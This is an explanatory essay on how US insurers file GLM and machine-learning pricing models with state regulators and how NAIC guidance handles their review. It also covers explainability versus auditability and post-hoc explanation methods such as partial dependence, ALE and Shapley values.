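# Insurance rating-model filings as a precedent for auditable AI

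## How insurance prices are built and regulated

A rate filing is the set of documents that a US insurer submits to a state regulator to justify its prices. For car and home insurance, many states expect the filing to describe the statistical model behind the prices and each fact about the customer that changes the premium, and to show enough of the arithmetic for an outsider to reproduce a customer's price. The duty to file prices goes back to the rating laws that states passed after 1945. States began reviewing models later, once insurers had started to price with them.

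Lending, medicine and other regulated fields now also use predictive models, some of them neural networks. Their regulators must work out what a company has to disclose before an outsider can check an automated decision, a question insurance regulators have worked on for years. How well the insurance answer applies to these fields depends on how insurers build prices and what the law requires of those prices.

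### From claims to a premium

An insurer must price a policy before knowing what it will cost, so it starts from the expected loss, the average amount that policies of a given kind will cost in claims over the policy period. Actuaries usually split this into frequency, the number of claims per unit of exposure (for instance, per car per year), and severity, the average cost of a claim. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a standard actuarial textbook, gives an example in which 7,500 claims produce $18,750,000 of reported losses, so severity is $2,500. Suppose those claims came from 150,000 cars, each insured for a year. Frequency is then 5%, and the expected loss per car, which actuaries call the pure premium, is 0.05 × $2,500 = $125.

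The premium also has to cover the cost of settling claims, the cost of selling and administering policies, and a provision for profit and contingencies, according to *U.S. Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation* (2026), a draft paper from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which state regulators coordinate. The draft stresses that premiums are forward-looking. A premium must pay for next year's losses and may not recoup last year's, so actuaries adjust past claims for inflation in repair costs and for claims that have yet to reach their final size.

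Few customers pay the average. An insurer varies the price by rating variables, which are facts about the customer, vehicle or property, such as a driver's age or the material of a roof. Each level of a rating variable carries a relativity, the number by which it multiplies the base price. The rating plan is the full set of these factors, tables and rules. Take a car policy with a base price of $600, a relativity of 1.6 for a young driver, 1.2 for the territory where the car is kept and 0.9 for a clean driving record:

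$600 × 1.6 × 1.2 × 0.9 = $1,036.80

Each relativity compares this customer with a reference customer whose relativity is 1.00. A driver of the reference age would pay $648 if everything else were the same, so age adds $388.80 to this customer's premium. In a cheaper territory, age would add fewer dollars but would still multiply the premium by 1.6.

Calculating a price requires the formula as well as the factors. Many insurers charge part of their expenses as a flat fee, added after the factors are multiplied. Training slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2012), the professional body for US property and casualty actuaries, show this form. If $50 of the $600 were such a fee, the same young driver would pay $550 × 1.6 × 1.2 × 0.9 + $50 = $1,000.40, while the reference customer would still pay $600. Someone who knew the three relativities and the $600 but not the fee would overestimate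 the young driver's price by $36.40.

### The model behind the relativities

Before insurers had much computing power, they often set relativities one variable at a time, comparing the average losses of young drivers with those of everyone else, then doing the same for each territory. That method counts some effects twice. If many young drivers live in territories with high losses, for example, the age comparison includes part of the territory effect. A generalized linear model (GLM) corrects for this overlap by estimating all the effects together.

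Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, describe the form that insurers almost always choose, a GLM with a "log link":

ln(mean cost) = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + … + bpxp

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the x's are the rating variables and the b's are coefficients that software estimates from past claims. The modeler also picks a probability distribution for the way actual losses scatter around the mean. It affects the fit but does not appear in the price. Applying the exponential function to both sides removes the logarithm and turns the sum into a product:

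mean cost = e^b0 × e^(b1x1) × e^(b2x2) × … × e^(bpxp)

Let x1 equal 1 for a young driver and 0 for anyone else. The second term is then e^b1 for the young driver and e^0, or 1, for everyone else. So e^b1 is the young-driver relativity, and anyone with a pocket calculator can convert the coefficient into a line of the rating plan. A coefficient of 0.470 gives 1.6, one of 0.182 gives 1.2, and one of −0.105 gives 0.9. A reviewer can tell from the sign of the coefficient whether a variable raises or lowers the price.

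When a variable has several levels, such as sedan, SUV, truck and van, the modeler picks one as the base, and the software estimates a separate coefficient for each of the others. A variable measured on a scale, such as age in years, gets a single coefficient in the simplest case. Goldburd and colleagues give an example model of claim severity with an intercept of 5.8, a coefficient of 0.1 for each year of driver age and −0.15 for married drivers. For a married driver of 25, the sum is 8.15, and e^8.15 is $3,463. Written as factors, the same prediction is $330.30 × 12.182 × 0.861, or $3,464. The two answers differ by a dollar because of rounding, so an insurer has to specify how it rounds in its filing if outsiders are to match a price to the cent.

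The numbers in that example are invented, but they illustrate why a readable coefficient is useful. A coefficient of 0.1 per year means that each additional year of age multiplies the expected claim by about 1.105, from the teens to old age. Goldburd and colleagues note elsewhere that the expected cost of insuring a car typically peaks for teenage drivers, falls through the twenties and thirties, and rises again late in life. A reviewer who knew this could object to a single straight-line age term in a model of total cost before running any test.

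GLM software also reports how uncertain each coefficient is. In another example, a coefficient of 0.48 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.79. In price terms, that is a relativity of 1.62, or a 62% surcharge, with a plausible range from 1.19 to 2.20. A reviewer can see from the table that the data are also consistent with a surcharge as low as 19%, which would make a large difference to a customer.

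Multiplication also has practical advantages. A plan that added and subtracted dollar amounts could produce a negative premium for a customer with enough discounts, and it would charge the same $500 for a traffic violation whether the base premium was $1,000 or $10,000.

The price a customer pays can still differ from the model's estimate. An August 2020 draft of the NAIC's guidance for reviewers, *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*, notes that insurers often adjust the raw output before they settle on relativities. Some inputs also come from other models, called sub-models. In *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing*, Chalk, Deacon and colleagues (2025) describe a common example, credit information. An insurer can put every credit-related fact into the main GLM, or it can build a separate credit score and enter only the score. They favor the second approach partly because it is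 more transparent, since one number then shows the total effect of credit on the price. However, it also gives the reviewer a second model to examine.

Generalized linear models (GLMs) remain the standard tool. According to the NAIC's 2020 draft, most predictive models in personal car and home rating plans used GLMs. The Casualty Actuarial Society includes the GLM monograph by Goldburd and colleagues on the syllabus of one of its professional exams, and it issued a revised version of the monograph in 2025.

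### Why the states regulate prices, and by what standard

Insurance is unusual among large American financial businesses because the states are its main regulators. In 1869, in *Paul v. Virginia*, the Supreme Court held that insurance was not interstate commerce, which left its regulation to the states. The Court reversed itself in 1944 in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association*, putting the states' authority in doubt. According to the NAIC's own history, *McCarran-Ferguson Act*, the NAIC proposed a bill to restore that authority, and Congress passed a version in March 1945.

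Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, codified as *Regulation of Insurance* (2023), a federal law overrides a state law regulating insurance only if the federal law specifically relates to insurance. The act also applies the main federal antitrust statutes to insurance only to the extent that state law does not regulate it. This antitrust provision gave both states and insurers a motive for active state regulation. Insurers rely on pooled claims data, and the NAIC considers that competitors who shared such data without state supervision would violate antitrust law. The NAIC also says that after 1945, regulators working together obtained stronger price regulation than the industry would otherwise have accepted. This account is plausible, although the association has an interest in defending state authority.

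The model laws of that period gave most states the standard that rates must not be excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory. Under the NAIC's 2026 draft, rates are excessive if they yield unreasonably high profits, inadequate if they are too low to cover expected losses and expenses and keep the insurer solvent, and unfairly discriminatory if they treat similar risks differently without an actuarial or other justification.

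The law bans inadequate rates because an insurer collects money now and pays claims later, so one that charges too little may fail when its customers need it. "Unfairly discriminatory" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Risk-based insurance charges people different prices, and the young driver's relativity of 1.6 is lawful under this standard if young drivers cost about 60% more to insure. Some states also forbid the use of traits such as race or religion. Testing a model for hidden effects on protected groups is a separate and more contested matter.

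Competition also limits overcharging to some extent, since an insurer that charges too much loses customers. The NAIC's draft gives reasons to doubt that competition is enough for home insurance: policies are complex and hard to compare, and insurers sometimes withdraw altogether from areas prone to hurricanes or wildfire.

### When and where insurers file

States agree on the standard far more than on timing. The NAIC's chart *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025) sorts their laws into types, three of which include most of the laws.

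Under prior approval, an insurer may not use a rate until the state has approved it. California applies this rule to private car insurance. Many prior-approval laws contain a "deemer" clause, under which a rate counts as approved if the state does not act within a fixed number of days (60 in California). A reviewer who needs longer has to act before that deadline.

Under file-and-use, an insurer must file a rate before using it but need not wait for specific approval, and the state can disapprove the rate later. Texas follows this rule for most lines, including car and home insurance. Under use-and-file, the insurer can charge the new price first and send the documents within a set period, which is ten days for personal lines in Missouri. Florida lets car insurers choose between the two, but an insurer that files after use must return the excess premium if the state finds the rate excessive.

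Flex-rating laws require approval only for rate changes above a certain percentage, and Wyoming requires no filing at all in competitive property and casualty markets. Even under a no-file law, the insurer must keep the records behind its rates and give them to the commissioner on request, so it must be able to justify prices it didn't need permission to charge. The type of law differs between states, and one state may also apply different types to different kinds of insurance. A national insurer can therefore have a model waiting for approval in one state while customers in another already pay prices based on it.

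After the rates take effect, state officials use market conduct examinations to check, among other things, whether an insurer charges the rates it filed. If it does not, they can order refunds or impose fines.

Insurers submit most filings through the System for Electronic Rate and Form Filing (SERFF), which the NAIC runs, and regulators review them there. The NAIC introduced SERFF in 1998 (Insurance Journal, 2004), and by 2019 insurers could use it in 47 states (ThinkAdvisor, *NAIC May Upgrade the SERFF Filing Database System*, 2019). The public can read the open portions of many filings for free through a site that the NAIC describes on its page *System for Electronic Rates and Forms Filing*, although each state decides what an insurer may keep confidential.

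The NAIC writes model laws that legislatures may adopt or ignore, but it cannot approve or reject rates. It also trains reviewers and publishes guidance, including a list of questions they may want to ask about a pricing model. NAMIC (2026), a trade association of mutual insurers, reported in August that recent sessions for regulators had covered using AI to review pricing GLMs.

### Models without a coefficient table

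In its 2020 draft, the NAIC warned that newer methods, including decision trees, random forests and neural networks, would make filed rating plans harder for regulators to understand and oversee.

A decision tree sorts customers by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver is under 25 and, if so, whether the car is worth more than $30,000. Each path ends in a prediction. One small tree is easy to read but usually predicts poorly, so modelers combine hundreds or thousands into a tree ensemble. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Gradient boosting grows trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. In both methods, the effect of age is spread across many branching points and depends at each one on the answers that led there, so it cannot be copied into a table as a single number.

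A neural network has weights, which resemble coefficients, and a large network may have millions of them. The network is arranged in several layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a simple curved or bent function, and feeds the results to the next layer. Only the first layer's weights apply to individual rating variables, because later layers work with mixtures of them.

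A network small enough to work by hand shows the problem. Let x1 be 1 for a young driver and x2 be 1 for a city territory, and suppose the network computes

ln(mean cost) = 6 + 0.5 × max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.5)

where max(0, …) replaces any negative number with zero. Outside the city, being young raises the second term from 0 to 0.25 and multiplies the expected cost by e^0.25, or 1.28. In the city it raises the term from 0.25 to 0.75 and multiplies the cost by e^0.5, or 1.65. The young-driver relativity is therefore 1.28 or 1.65 depending on the address, and neither figure appears anywhere in the formula.

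A GLM can represent the same pattern, which statisticians call an interaction, but only if the modeler adds a term for young city drivers. That term has its own coefficient, and a reviewer can ask why it is there. The network learns the interaction during training without anyone specifying it. A reviewer could list all four combinations of two yes-or-no variables, but thirty such variables have more than a billion combinations.

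Models that learn interactions between rating factors from data appeal to insurers because they may predict losses better. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) compares a generalized linear model (GLM) with several kinds of neural network that receive the same rating factors, and it describes the difference as how much of the rating structure the modeler specifies and how much the model learns from data. Real losses contain interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. In artificial car-insurance data built for teaching, Chalk and colleagues multiply a base claim frequency of 5% by 4.65 for a 17-year-old man but by 2.55 for a 17-year-old woman. If the gap between the sexes narrows with age, no single factor for sex will fit every driver.

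An insurer can use a neural network as the pricing model itself or as a sub-model that produces an input for an ordinary GLM, such as a score based on a photograph of a roof. Both count here as neural components.

### Explainable and auditable

Explainability and auditability are different properties, though people often treat them as the same. The difference seldom matters for a generalized linear model (GLM), but it matters a great deal for a neural component.

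A model is explainable when a person can learn which inputs changed an output, in which direction, and why that effect is reasonable. It is auditable when an independent party can check its documents, reproduce its outputs and test its behavior. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) connects auditability to the ordinary meaning of an audit, a systematic and independent evaluation based on evidence. It lists both a system's design and the organization around it among the things that make an audit possible.

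Suppose an insurer prices car insurance with a network of two million weights. It stores the exact version in use, along with the software, the training data and a record of how its staff built and tested the model. An examiner loads the network, enters the young driver from the earlier example and gets $1,036.80, the price the driver was charged. She enters ten thousand invented drivers, changes only their territory, and measures how each price changes. She can also compare the network's predictions with claims that were not in its training data. This model is auditable to a high standard. But if the young driver asks why the premium is $1,036.80, the examiner cannot point to three factors and a base price. She can compute a post-hoc explanation, an estimate of each input's contribution derived from the model's inputs and outputs, but she would have to show separately that it is faithful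 to what the network does.

A one-page table of relativities is easy to explain, but if the insurer has lost the claims data behind it, nobody can check whether the numbers were justified.

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) makes a similar distinction for financial firms. It treats explainability and reproducibility as two ways to verify a decision, and the applicable standard may require either one. It adds that explanations depend on their audience, so one that satisfies an actuary may mean nothing to a policyholder. The paper describes reproducibility as the harder of the two to achieve, because a bank that relies on an outside AI provider can keep good records of its own but cannot preserve the provider's model by itself. By contrast, an insurer that trains and stores its own network can reproduce any price but struggles to explain it.

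Insurance regulation developed around a model that did well in both respects, so regulators seldom had to specify which one a rule was meant to secure. With neural networks, they have to make that distinction. Which of the things regulators ask about a pricing model can a neural component supply? And what would lending, medicine and other regulated uses of AI have to change, in their laws as well as their models, before a comparable system could work there?

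## What insurers file about a pricing model and how it is reviewed

State reviewers judge an insurer's pricing model from the documents in the rate filing and the insurer's answers to written questions, usually without rebuilding the model. Since 2020 the NAIC has published lists of what those documents should contain, first for GLMs, then for tree ensembles and most recently for neural networks.

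### One model from submission to decision

When a home insurer wants to use a new GLM in a state that requires prior approval, its actuaries can prepare the filing from checklists that the NAIC's model reviewers wrote for regulators to share with insurers. An October 2025 revision of the checklists appears with the NAIC's *2026 Proposed Charges* (2025). The insurer first explains what the model predicts and whether it is new or a "refresh", meaning the state already has a version on file with the same data sources, variables and assumptions. It then describes each data source and lists every variable with its possible values.

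The insurer then presents its evidence that the model works. For each variable, it can supply the coefficient and its p-value, which is the probability of getting a coefficient at least that far from zero if the variable had no real effect. It also takes policies kept out of the training data, sorts them by predicted cost, divides them into equal groups and plots each group's average prediction beside its average actual loss. If the model is good, the two lines rise together from the group with the lowest predicted cost to the group with the highest.

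The filing must also explain how the insurer got from the model's results to its prices. Under the checklist, the insurer highlights any gap above 10% between the relativity the model indicates and the one it files. For example, if the model indicates 1.60 for an old roof and the insurer files 1.40, the filed figure is 12.5% lower, so the insurer highlights it. A "dislocation analysis" shows how many current customers would see their premiums rise or fall, in steps of 5%, and describes who would face the largest changes. The insurer also guarantees to keep the modeling data for at least seven years. An analyst at Minnesota's Department of Commerce asked the NAIC where the seven years came from and why the guarantee counted as essential. The guarantee matters because the model can be audited only while the insurer keeps its data.

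The reviewer sends the insurer written questions about the filing, known as objections. The insurer answers in writing, sometimes with new tests or a changed rating plan, and the reviewer can object again. The exchange ends when the state approves or rejects the filing or the insurer withdraws it. In a file-and-use state, the exchange can take place while customers are already paying the new prices.

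In autumn 2025, Pennsylvania's reviewers had to object three times to a territory level labeled "unknown" in one insurer's plan. The rate for that level was more than 1,000% above the rate for a known territory. The state approved the filing only after the insurer removed it. Michael McKenney of the Pennsylvania Insurance Department described the case to the Casualty Actuarial and Statistical Task Force, the committee of state regulators that maintains the guidance on models. The minutes are in the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force Virtual Meeting* (2025).

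Other "unknown" levels are harder to judge because a relativity of 1.00 can look neutral when it isn't. Suppose half the customers with known data get a relativity of 0.97 and half get 1.00, while customers with missing data also get 1.00. The average for customers with known data is 0.985, and an insurer that introduces such a discount raises its base price to compensate, so a customer with missing data pays about 1.5% more than that average.

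At an August 2025 meeting recorded in the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2025), McKenney put a similar example to Roosevelt Mosley, a consulting actuary, who also preferred 0.985. They disagreed about whether to keep a variable when one customer in four has no data for it. Mosley argued that dropping it would make prices less accurate for the other three, while McKenney objected to the inaccurate price for the fourth. States have no agreed standard for such cases, and McKenney warned in November that settling them one filing at a time would slow reviews and drain regulators' resources.

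### The questions in the white paper

The checklists were developed from *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*, the white paper that the task force adopted in September 2020 and the NAIC's full membership adopted in April 2021. The NAIC (2025) reprints it in the June 2025 draft of its *Model Review Manual*. The white paper concentrates on GLMs for personal car and home insurance, partly because many state regulators already knew such filings well.

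The white paper sets out four best practices for reviewers. They should make sure the rating factors produce rates that meet the legal standard, understand the data and every part of the model, and evaluate how the model fits into the rating plan and improves it. They should also leave room for competition and innovation, which includes protecting trade secrets and finishing in reasonable time. The last practice can conflict with the others, because checking every assumption takes longer.

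An appendix turns these aims into dozens of numbered information elements that a reviewer may ask an insurer to supply. They fall into three groups, in the order an insurer works: selecting the model's input, building the model, and turning its output into the filed rating plan. The input group has 18 elements, ranging from the source of each dataset to the treatment of duplicate records. Each element has a level from 1 to 4 that indicates how far into a review it becomes necessary.

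| Level | When the reviewer needs it | Example for a GLM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To begin the review | How the insurer handled missing data |
| 2 | To continue with all but the most basic models | Whether data from other states suit the state of the filing |
| 3 | When levels 1 and 2 leave a concern unresolved | A correlation matrix, which shows which variables tend to move together |
| 4 | When a serious concern remains after level 3 | A list of variables the insurer tried and rejected, with reasons |

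The level 4 example shows why a reviewer might want to see more than the finished model. If an insurer tests 1,000 variables that have no real connection with losses, about one of them will have a p-value of 0.001 or less by chance. The same p-value would be strong evidence if the insurer had tested only that variable. The NAIC makes this point too, but it reserves the list of rejected variables for the most troubled reviews. A reviewer who has only the final coefficients cannot tell how many other variables the insurer tried, so there is a case for requesting the list earlier, especially when software searches for variables automatically.

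Small samples are another hazard. GLM software produces a coefficient for a roof type with twenty claims just as it does for one with twenty thousand, without adjusting for the smaller sample. Only the confidence interval shows how much less certain the first estimate is. The white paper therefore recommends that a filing include evidence that the rating plan predicts losses, as well as evidence about the model.

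The list is long, but the NAIC estimates that insurers should already have internal documents for more than half of it. About a quarter of the elements would need minimal analysis and another quarter deeper analysis. As a general standard, the documents should be complete enough for a qualified outsider to judge whether the model suits its purpose. This standard is close to a definition of an auditable model and is not specific to GLMs, although most of the statistical tests in the appendix are.

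### New questions for trees and neural networks

Some of the original elements make no sense for a model without coefficients. The NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) adapts the elements to random forests and gradient boosting and keeps the four levels. Many elements are the same, since an insurer has to clean its data whatever model it uses, but others changed because trees work differently. For a GLM, a reviewer checks at level 1 whether the same data enter both the main model and a sub-model, because GLMs handle variables that carry the same information poorly. A tree can handle them by splitting on only one, so the NAIC moved this check to level 3. Under the new appendix, insurers should also explain how the trees handle a category absent from the training data, such as a new car model.

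The NAIC's 2025 checklist covers in detail the settings that modelers choose before training a tree ensemble. These include the number of trees and the maximum depth, which is the largest number of yes-or-no questions allowed on any path through a tree. A tree of depth three can combine at most three variables in one prediction, so depth limits how complicated the interactions can become. In gradient boosting, modelers also set the learning rate, the share of each new tree's correction that the model adopts. If the model underestimates a group's losses and a new tree's correction is $100, a learning rate of 0.1 adds $10 to the prediction, and later trees can correct the rest.

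A model with too many trees, or trees that are too deep, can overfit, meaning it learns chance patterns in the training data that will not recur. Insurers explain how they chose these settings and plot the model's error against the number of trees to show that each added tree reduces it. This plot is a weak check if it uses training data, because extra trees can keep reducing the error there long after they stop improving predictions for new customers. Comparing predicted and actual losses on policies held out of training, which the checklist also includes, is a better test.

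The insurer also supplies at least one plot of each variable's effect on the predictions and explains why the pattern is reasonable. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), a trade group for insurers, considered parts of an earlier draft unworkable. APCIA saw no way to fill in the draft's table of current and proposed factors, because no tree in a new ensemble corresponds to a particular tree in the old one.

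Additive models and regularized GLMs required less rewriting. A generalized additive model replaces a variable's single coefficient with a fitted curve, so the effect of age, for example, doesn't have to follow a straight line. A regularized GLM has a penalty that pulls coefficients toward zero unless the data support them. The penalty reduces overfitting, but the modeler no longer has the usual p-values. The insurer can instead refit the model on at least 100 random resamples of the data and show that the coefficients stay stable. The NAIC has an appendix for each type of model. According to the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2024), the task force adopted the appendix for regularized GLMs in November 2024 after lowering the priority of some items in response to comments.

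One of the NAIC's 2025 checklists also gives guidance for neural networks. The insurer reports the number of layers and units, the learning rate and other training settings, and describes what it did to prevent overfitting. If the network uses ordinary variables, the insurer supplies Shapley plots, a post-hoc explanation that divides each prediction among the inputs. It also comments on what drove the ten worst scores and, where they exist, ten false positives and ten false negatives. For a network that analyzes photographs, the insurer supplies heat maps showing which parts of the image most affected the result. The insurer must also explain how consumers can appeal and whether a person with an objective list of criteria could reproduce the network's prediction.

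This checklist is better suited to a network that classifies roofs as good or bad than to one that sets a premium. It includes a confusion matrix, a table that counts right and wrong classifications, although a pricing network predicts an amount of money. It lacks the GLM checklist's full list of variables, dislocation analysis and worked examples of individual prices. APCIA complained in July 2025 that the draft treated neural networks only as classifiers, and the October revision still does. When a network feeds a GLM, the GLM's checklist covers most of the missing items. Under these checklists, an insurer that used a network as the whole pricing model would face fewer questions about its prices than one that used a GLM, unless the reviewer borrowed items from the other lists.

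### The NAIC's own reviewers

Many state insurance departments lack an actuary or have little money to hire one for a model review. The NAIC began building a central team after a 2018 decision by its executive committee. Under the NAIC's draft manual, a state that has signed an agreement can ask the team for a technical report at no charge. The regulator first checks a shared database, since another state may already have a report on the same model. Only regulators can use the database or read the reports, and the NAIC does not publish the list of participating states.

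This secrecy protects insurers' models from competitors, but it also keeps the analysis from the company that built the model, so the company may have to respond to objections without seeing the analysis behind them. Allstate, one of the largest US car and home insurers, asked the NAIC to notify a company when the team reviews its model and to give it a copy of the report. Allstate argued that the report would help a company improve later filings and answer other states' questions more easily. NAMIC also wanted companies to see the reports.

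The task force adopted the manual on November 4, 2025, with one abstention. The NAIC's record of the vote links to a text dated August 1, 2025, and to the October revision of the checklists. The workload rules described here come from the June draft.

Under that draft, the team reviews models only from the 20 largest insurance groups and from vendors that are licensed or operate in ten or more states. It can make exceptions, such as for an innovative model from a smaller company. Each state may submit two models for a first review each calendar month, and states that have made fewer requests in the previous six months get priority. The team also keeps at least four places a month open for states that must respond to a filing within a limited time, often 30 days.

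APCIA objected to the use of company size. It argued that large insurers can afford skilled modelers, so the rule may miss the companies whose models most need checking. It proposed that the NAIC also consider complaints per policy, or a grade from A to C for how well a company manages its models. Both sides have a point. One report on a national insurer can save work in dozens of states, but a small company's faulty model may never get a specialist review, though it affects fewer customers.

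The team neither decides nor recommends whether a state should accept a model or any variable in it, and it does not write the objections sent to the insurer. It also does not analyze whether a model's inputs correlate with legally protected traits, or whether its prices have a disparate impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on a protected group. A state that wants such an analysis must arrange it separately, and a favorable technical report is not evidence that the model would pass one.

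Companies have sometimes been unclear about this limit. In December 2025 the task force's chair, Christian Citarella of New Hampshire, corrected a consulting firm that had referred in a webinar to the team's acceptance of its model. He said that the team does not accept, approve or endorse models, and that two regulators may reach different decisions from the same report because their laws differ. When another regulator asked whether the team alerts states to fundamental flaws, an NAIC staff member replied that every issue is in the report and the database. The NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2026) records the exchange. The NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025) describes the reports as working papers.

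### Time and staff

Most of the available figures on review time are targets. Within two business days of a request, the team gives the state a date for its report, and the state can accept the date or withdraw the request. The team aims to review an insurer's answers within 30 days of receiving them. It reserves three slots for each model, one for the first review and two for the insurer's answers, so a state that uses its full monthly allowance of two models takes up six slots. The NAIC's draft manual doesn't give the length of past reviews or the number of reviewers. Under the manual, the task force is to compare the queue with the staff every quarter.

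Under these targets, a first report, the insurer's answers and a second review of up to 30 days cannot reliably fit within the 30-day limit that some states set. When they don't fit, the state has to extend the limit where its law allows, reject the filing, or decide without the second review. Incomplete filings lengthen the process. The NAIC expects each filing to need one fewer report if states insist on full documentation before they send a model to the team.

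NAMIC told the NAIC that, in its members' experience, the team's reviews tend to be slower than the states' own. It gave no figures, and its members benefit from quick approval, but the claim is plausible because the team's report adds a step before the state decides. NAMIC feared that the monthly limit would cause further delay. It urged states to rebuild their own staffs, since the states hold the legal authority.

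Staffing also affects which problems regulators find. At the NAIC's November 2025 meeting, George Bradner of Connecticut said that some states were catching questionable "unknown" levels while others lacked the manpower to do so. An insurer could therefore have to withdraw a factor in one state but keep charging it in another where the law is at least as strict.

### Whether the guidance has become law

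NAMIC and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the guidance was creating new legal standards. No legislature had voted for the information elements, yet an insurer might have to satisfy them before changing its prices.

In the white paper, the NAIC replies that the document is not meant to change the legal standards for approving a rating plan, and could not do so. States keep their full authority over rates. A reviewer need not request every element on the list for every filing, and may request information that is not on it. Legally, the reply is correct, because only a state can require its insurers to file anything.

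In practice, the line between guidance and requirement is less clear. According to the white paper, states with prior-approval laws often already require answers on many of the elements. The draft manual encourages states to update their filing requirements whenever the task force adopts new guidance, and a state must send the team the items on the checklist to get a review. Some items are also now requested more routinely. The white paper places a rational explanation for each variable at level 3, for reviews with unresolved concerns, but the NAIC's 2025 checklist lists it as essential information, which the team requests before it writes a first full report. NAMIC asked for this item to be removed, but NAIC staff kept it because regulators wanted it.

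The critics are therefore right about much of the effect, but they are wrong about the source of the obligation, because a state that copies the checklist into its filing instructions is using authority it already had. An insurer that thinks a question goes beyond the state's rating law can refuse to answer, but under prior approval it risks having its filing rejected and must keep charging its old prices while it contests the point.

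## Showing why a variable belongs in the price

A reviewer who knows that a variable raises the price by 20% may still want to know why it should be related to claims. The white paper on GLMs put that question at level 3, but the NAIC's 2022 appendix on tree ensembles moved it to level 1, which means a reviewer needs the answer before starting the review.

Under item B.3.d of the appendix, the reviewer obtains at least one plot of how each variable relates to the predicted losses, and a "rational explanation" for the relationship. The guidance beside the item limits the written commentary to "variables of concern." Under the same guidance, considering possible causes may be relevant, but proving causation is "neither practical nor expected." An insurer doesn't automatically have to drop a variable it can't explain, but the reviewer may examine that variable more closely.

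Item C.2.a, at level 2, covers everything in the filed rating plan, including factors that were not in the model. The insurer describes how each factor relates to the risk of loss, including how it affects customers' behavior. The reference to behavior suits speeding tickets better than the age of a roof. The plots should also match the direction the insurer expects, which gives the item some force because a plot can contradict that expectation. If the insurer writes that older roofs cost more but the curve falls after year 15, it needs to explain the discrepancy.

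### Three ways to plot a variable

A variable's effect in a tree ensemble differs from customer to customer, so a plot has to summarize the differences. The NAIC names three post-hoc explanation methods for doing this, and an insurer can choose among them.

Partial dependence is the simplest. To find the height of the plot at age 20, the modeler takes every customer in the data, changes the recorded age to 20, leaves everything else alone and averages the model's predictions. With f for the model and z1 to zn for the other facts about the n customers, the plot at value v is

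PD(v) = [f(v, z1) + f(v, z2) + … + f(v, zn)] / n

When the variable is related to the others, this procedure invents customers who could not exist. Suppose a home insurer records whether a house has a swimming pool and whether it has a pool fence. Half the houses have both and half have neither, because local law requires the fence. The model predicts liability claims of $100 a year for a house with neither and $200 for a house with both. For a pool without a fence, or a fence without a pool, it returns $500. The training data contained no such house, so nothing kept those two predictions sensible. The partial dependence plot for the pool averages them in anyway:

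No pool: ($100 + $500) / 2 = $300

Pool: ($500 + $200) / 2 = $350

Real houses average $100 without a pool and $200 with one. The plot overstates both figures and shows an increase of about 17% instead of a doubling.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots reduce this problem by moving each customer only a short distance. The modeler divides the variable's range into narrow intervals. For an interval from a to b, the calculation uses only the customers already inside it:

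step(a, b) = average of [f(b, zi) − f(a, zi)] over the customers i in the interval

The height of the plot at v is the sum of the steps up to v, minus a constant that makes the average height over all customers zero.

Take ten houses aged 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5 years, all with their original wiring, and a model that predicts

cost = 100 + 10 × (house age) + 4 × (house age − wiring age)²

The last term is zero for every real house, so the predicted cost rises by $10 with each year of age. Partial dependence pairs each house age with all ten wiring ages. Its plot starts at $233 for a new house, falls to $183 at five years and rises to $333 at ten. The ALE calculation moves the 3.5-year-old house only from 3 to 4 years, which raises its prediction from $131 to $141. The prediction for every other house also rises by $10, so the ALE plot is a straight rising line.

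A reviewer with only the partial dependence plot would ask why new houses cost more to insure than five-year-old ones. The insurer could reasonably answer that builders' mistakes come to light in the first few years, even though the pattern affects none of its customers.

ALE produces the same $50 difference as partial dependence in the swimming pool plot. A yes-or-no variable can't change by a small amount, so the calculation still needs the impossible houses.

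Shapley values start from a single customer. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the variables are the members, and the sum to divide is the gap between the customer's price and the base price. Suppose the base price is $600, a young driver alone would bring it to $960, the territory alone would bring it to $720, and the two together bring it to $1,152. The amount that age adds depends on which variable comes first:

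Age first: $960 − $600 = $360

Age second: $1,152 − $720 = $432

The Shapley value for age is the average, $396. For the territory, the two amounts are $120 and $192, and the average is $156. Together they account for the whole $552. With p variables, the value for variable j is a weighted sum over every set S of the other variables, including the empty set:

φj = Σ [|S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [price(S and j) − price(S)]

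Here |S| is the number of variables in S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those variables come before j.

The $396 is a dollar amount, not a relativity, so it would change with the territory. If the insurer splits the logarithm of the price instead, the order no longer matters and the shares are 0.470 and 0.182, the GLM coefficients for relativities of 1.6 and 1.2. A filing with Shapley plots therefore has to state which scale the plots use.

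The filing also has to state what "the territory alone" means when the model requires a value for every variable. Filling in the other values from all customers again produces impossible houses. Filling them in from similar customers avoids this, but can credit a variable with an effect it doesn't have on the price. If a model used only the swimming pool, the fence would still receive half the credit, because the two always go together.

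The NAIC warns reviewers that partial dependence assumes variables are independent. The correlation matrix would show whether that assumption holds, but it is only a level 3 item, on the ground that correlated inputs cause fewer problems for trees than for GLMs. That reasoning applies to fitting the model but not to reading its plots, so reviewers would benefit from requesting the matrix along with the plots. In comments the NAIC published in 2025, APCIA wanted flexibility to use Shapley values instead of the standard variable importance plots where Shapley values are more meaningful. Giving insurers more freedom over the method makes it easier for them to file whichever plot is simplest to explain.

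### How the wording on causation changed

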